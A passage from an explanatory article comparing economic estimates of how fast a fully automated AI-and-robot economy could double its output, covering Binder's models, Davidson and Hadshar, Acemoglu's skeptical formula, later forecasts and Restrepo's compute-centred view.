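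An economy that ran entirely on nuclear power would double in about 1.4 years, compared with 0.9 years for one that could keep burning fossil fuels at today's costs. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, doubling would take 1.5 years. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so solar power would probably slow growth further.

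### Starting from today's economy

The doubling times given so far apply to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. The United States has too many shops, offices and homes for maximum growth, and too few machine-tool factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the country could change its mix without reducing anyone's current consumption.

Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because both industries are small now. Power generation would be the slowest of the important industries to double, because it is already large and needs expensive equipment. With factories running as they do now, its first doubling would take 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. With factories running around the clock, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, or 4.3 if the country also saved only half its output and new capital took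 half a year to come into use.

In the around-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million in about year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder considers this broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimates for the first few years.

A slow start in investment would delay growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%.

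All these figures assume that companies keep using today's production methods. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that better choices among existing methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. Companies would also have reason to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a 30-year machine would spend almost all of its life in an economy that had outgrown it.

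Other savings would come from using more labour, supplied by robots and chips. Over the past 70 years, American factories have replaced workers with expensive equipment. Binder calculates that robots and chips could do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, so returning to older methods might be cheaper. A steel mill using 1947 methods might need fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it would need far less machinery per tonne of steel. A fully automated economy could therefore use more robots and computing per tonne of steel than replacing today's steelworkers would require.

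These estimates are much less certain than the one-year figure. Binder is most confident in the savings from removing offices and other facilities for people. That change alone gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months, with delays included and factories running around the clock.

### Software first, industry later

Davidson and Hadshar published a less detailed estimate in May 2025 and also arrived at a doubling time of about a year. They first got two years by comparing the value that American factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. They then shortened that estimate because robots could work day and night under better management.

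Their second method was to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. They assumed that a $100,000 robot would work three times as many hours as a person and get twice as much done per hour:

> $40,000 a year × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year
>
> $100,000 / $240,000 = 5 months

The estimate that the number of robots could double in five months was rejected because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it. Doubling that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks. Accounting for the factories raised the estimate to between one and two years, and accounting for cheap AI labour in design and management lowered it to a year or less.

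Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid progress in software to begin before rapid growth in industry. Developers have far more data on office work than on physical work, and can test software without building anything. A company can start millions of copies of a capable model almost as soon as it is trained, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

They therefore expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers. People would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would reorganise the factories around them and tell them how to do each job. The extra spending would go on chips rather than robot bodies. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, the rate in Binder's appendix, 1 PFLOP/s would cost about 67 cents an hour, which is very little compared with a worker's wage.

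Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, had described a similar sequence in a 2023 interview with Patel. AI would first guide human workers while manufacturers converted existing plants, such as car factories, to make robots. The robots would then take over the work.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better management and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. This looks too high, partly because better-run companies also tend to have better workers, so the first two gains probably overlap. In the American data that Binder uses, plants at the 90th percentile of productivity produce only about 50% more than average from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap. Office workers who moved to manual jobs would also need machines, which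 would have to be built first.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate after this stage. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before cheaper production doubled the growth rate. Todd assumes that production costs fall 20% with each doubling. At that rate, three doublings, the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range, would roughly halve the price. Binder's one-year figure doesn't include any such fall in costs.

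### Why many economists expect much less

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American output over a decade. The core of the estimate is a simple formula:

> productivity gain = share of tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If companies can profitably use AI for 5% of tasks and save 15% on each, productivity rises by 0.75%, the product of the two percentages. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and reached a very different conclusion.

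Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed no improvement in AI after 2023. Acemoglu's formula also leaves out the continued production of new workers, which keeps output doubling in Binder's calculation. If AI did all work for 8% of today's wages, and wages make up 60% of the economy's costs, the formula would give a single gain of about 55%.

So far the data look more like Acemoglu's forecast. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effects on overall productivity still appear small and that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. This is weak evidence about full automation, because robots still do hardly any of the work that Binder's economy depends on.

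More recent forecasts allow for much better AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect the explosion in AI's abilities to continue, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would double output in 14 to 18 years.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute modelled three possibilities for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, enough to double output in five years. In their model, AI automates only cognitive work, so even the extreme scenario has no self-expanding industry.

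Binder doesn't predict when full automation will arrive, and treats both 2030 and 2050 as possible. If it arrives in 2045, Moll and Imas could be right about the next 15 years and Binder about what follows. If it arrives in 2030, their views conflict with Binder's, because a fourfold increase in electricity output within about six years would be hard to reconcile with 5% growth. Even then, GDP could grow more slowly than the physical output Binder measures, as manufactured goods became cheaper.

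Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, that would take about five years. But this assumes that everyone can learn the remaining task. If only half of the workers could, growth would stop after a tenfold increase, about a year earlier. If the task needed rare skills that took a decade to learn, it could limit growth almost immediately.

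Other tasks may be possible to automate but too expensive. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) cites an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty yearly halvings reduce a cost a million-fold, so a system for these tasks must now cost vastly more than the labour it saves, probably because each task needs its own system. A general-purpose robot would spread the cost of development over many tasks, which is why Binder's result depends so much on AI that can do everything.

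### What if compute is the scarce input?

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also assumes that AI can do all economically useful work, but gives computing power a much larger role. Some work is essential for growth, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure. Restrepo calls this bottleneck work, and shows that the economy would eventually automate all of it. People might keep some supplementary jobs, such as live entertainment, which do not have to expand for the rest of the economy to grow.

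In the simplest case, where all work is essential, output depends on a single total:

> output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all human workers)

*A* is the output from each unit of computing. Because the number of workers is limited, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does scientific research, that growth rate is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β = 3 and computing power grows 30% a year, output would grow 40% a year.

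Restrepo gets this result partly by definition. For physical work, Restrepo's definition of "computing power" includes the energy that machines need, and Restrepo assumes the machines are available for computers to control. Binder counts the machines, buildings and mines separately, and finds that they use up most of the investment. AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Even with full automation, factories could not have grown nearly as fast, so counting only chips would greatly overstate growth.

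Restrepo's approach is more useful for the first few years, when chips could be scarce. A worker's pay then depends on the value of the computing that the worker saves. If each mind needs 1 PFLOP/s, Binder's server could do $900 worth of work an hour at human wages of $30 an hour, but it rents for about $20 an hour. If AI could suddenly do every job, companies would bid up the price of computing until it was much closer to what they saved by using it. The high price would pay for more data centres, which would later bring the price down.

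Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for taking the growth of computing power as given. They point out that performance per dollar for ordinary processors improved by 48% a year in the decade to 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips still improve by about 30% to 40% a year, but if they slowed in the same way, each increase in computing would cost proportionally more. Thompson and colleagues also note that other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, could limit growth even if computing were plentiful.

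How long the scarcity would last depends largely on how much computing each mind needs. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 perform about 40 million PFLOP/s. If each mind needed 1 PFLOP/s and worked around the clock, these chips could replace about 175 million full-time workers, or 5% of the world's total. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it could replace all 3.6 billion in early 2029. Each tenfold increase in the computing needed per mind would add about two and a half years, so at 100 PFLOP/s the stock would not be large enough until about the end of 2033.
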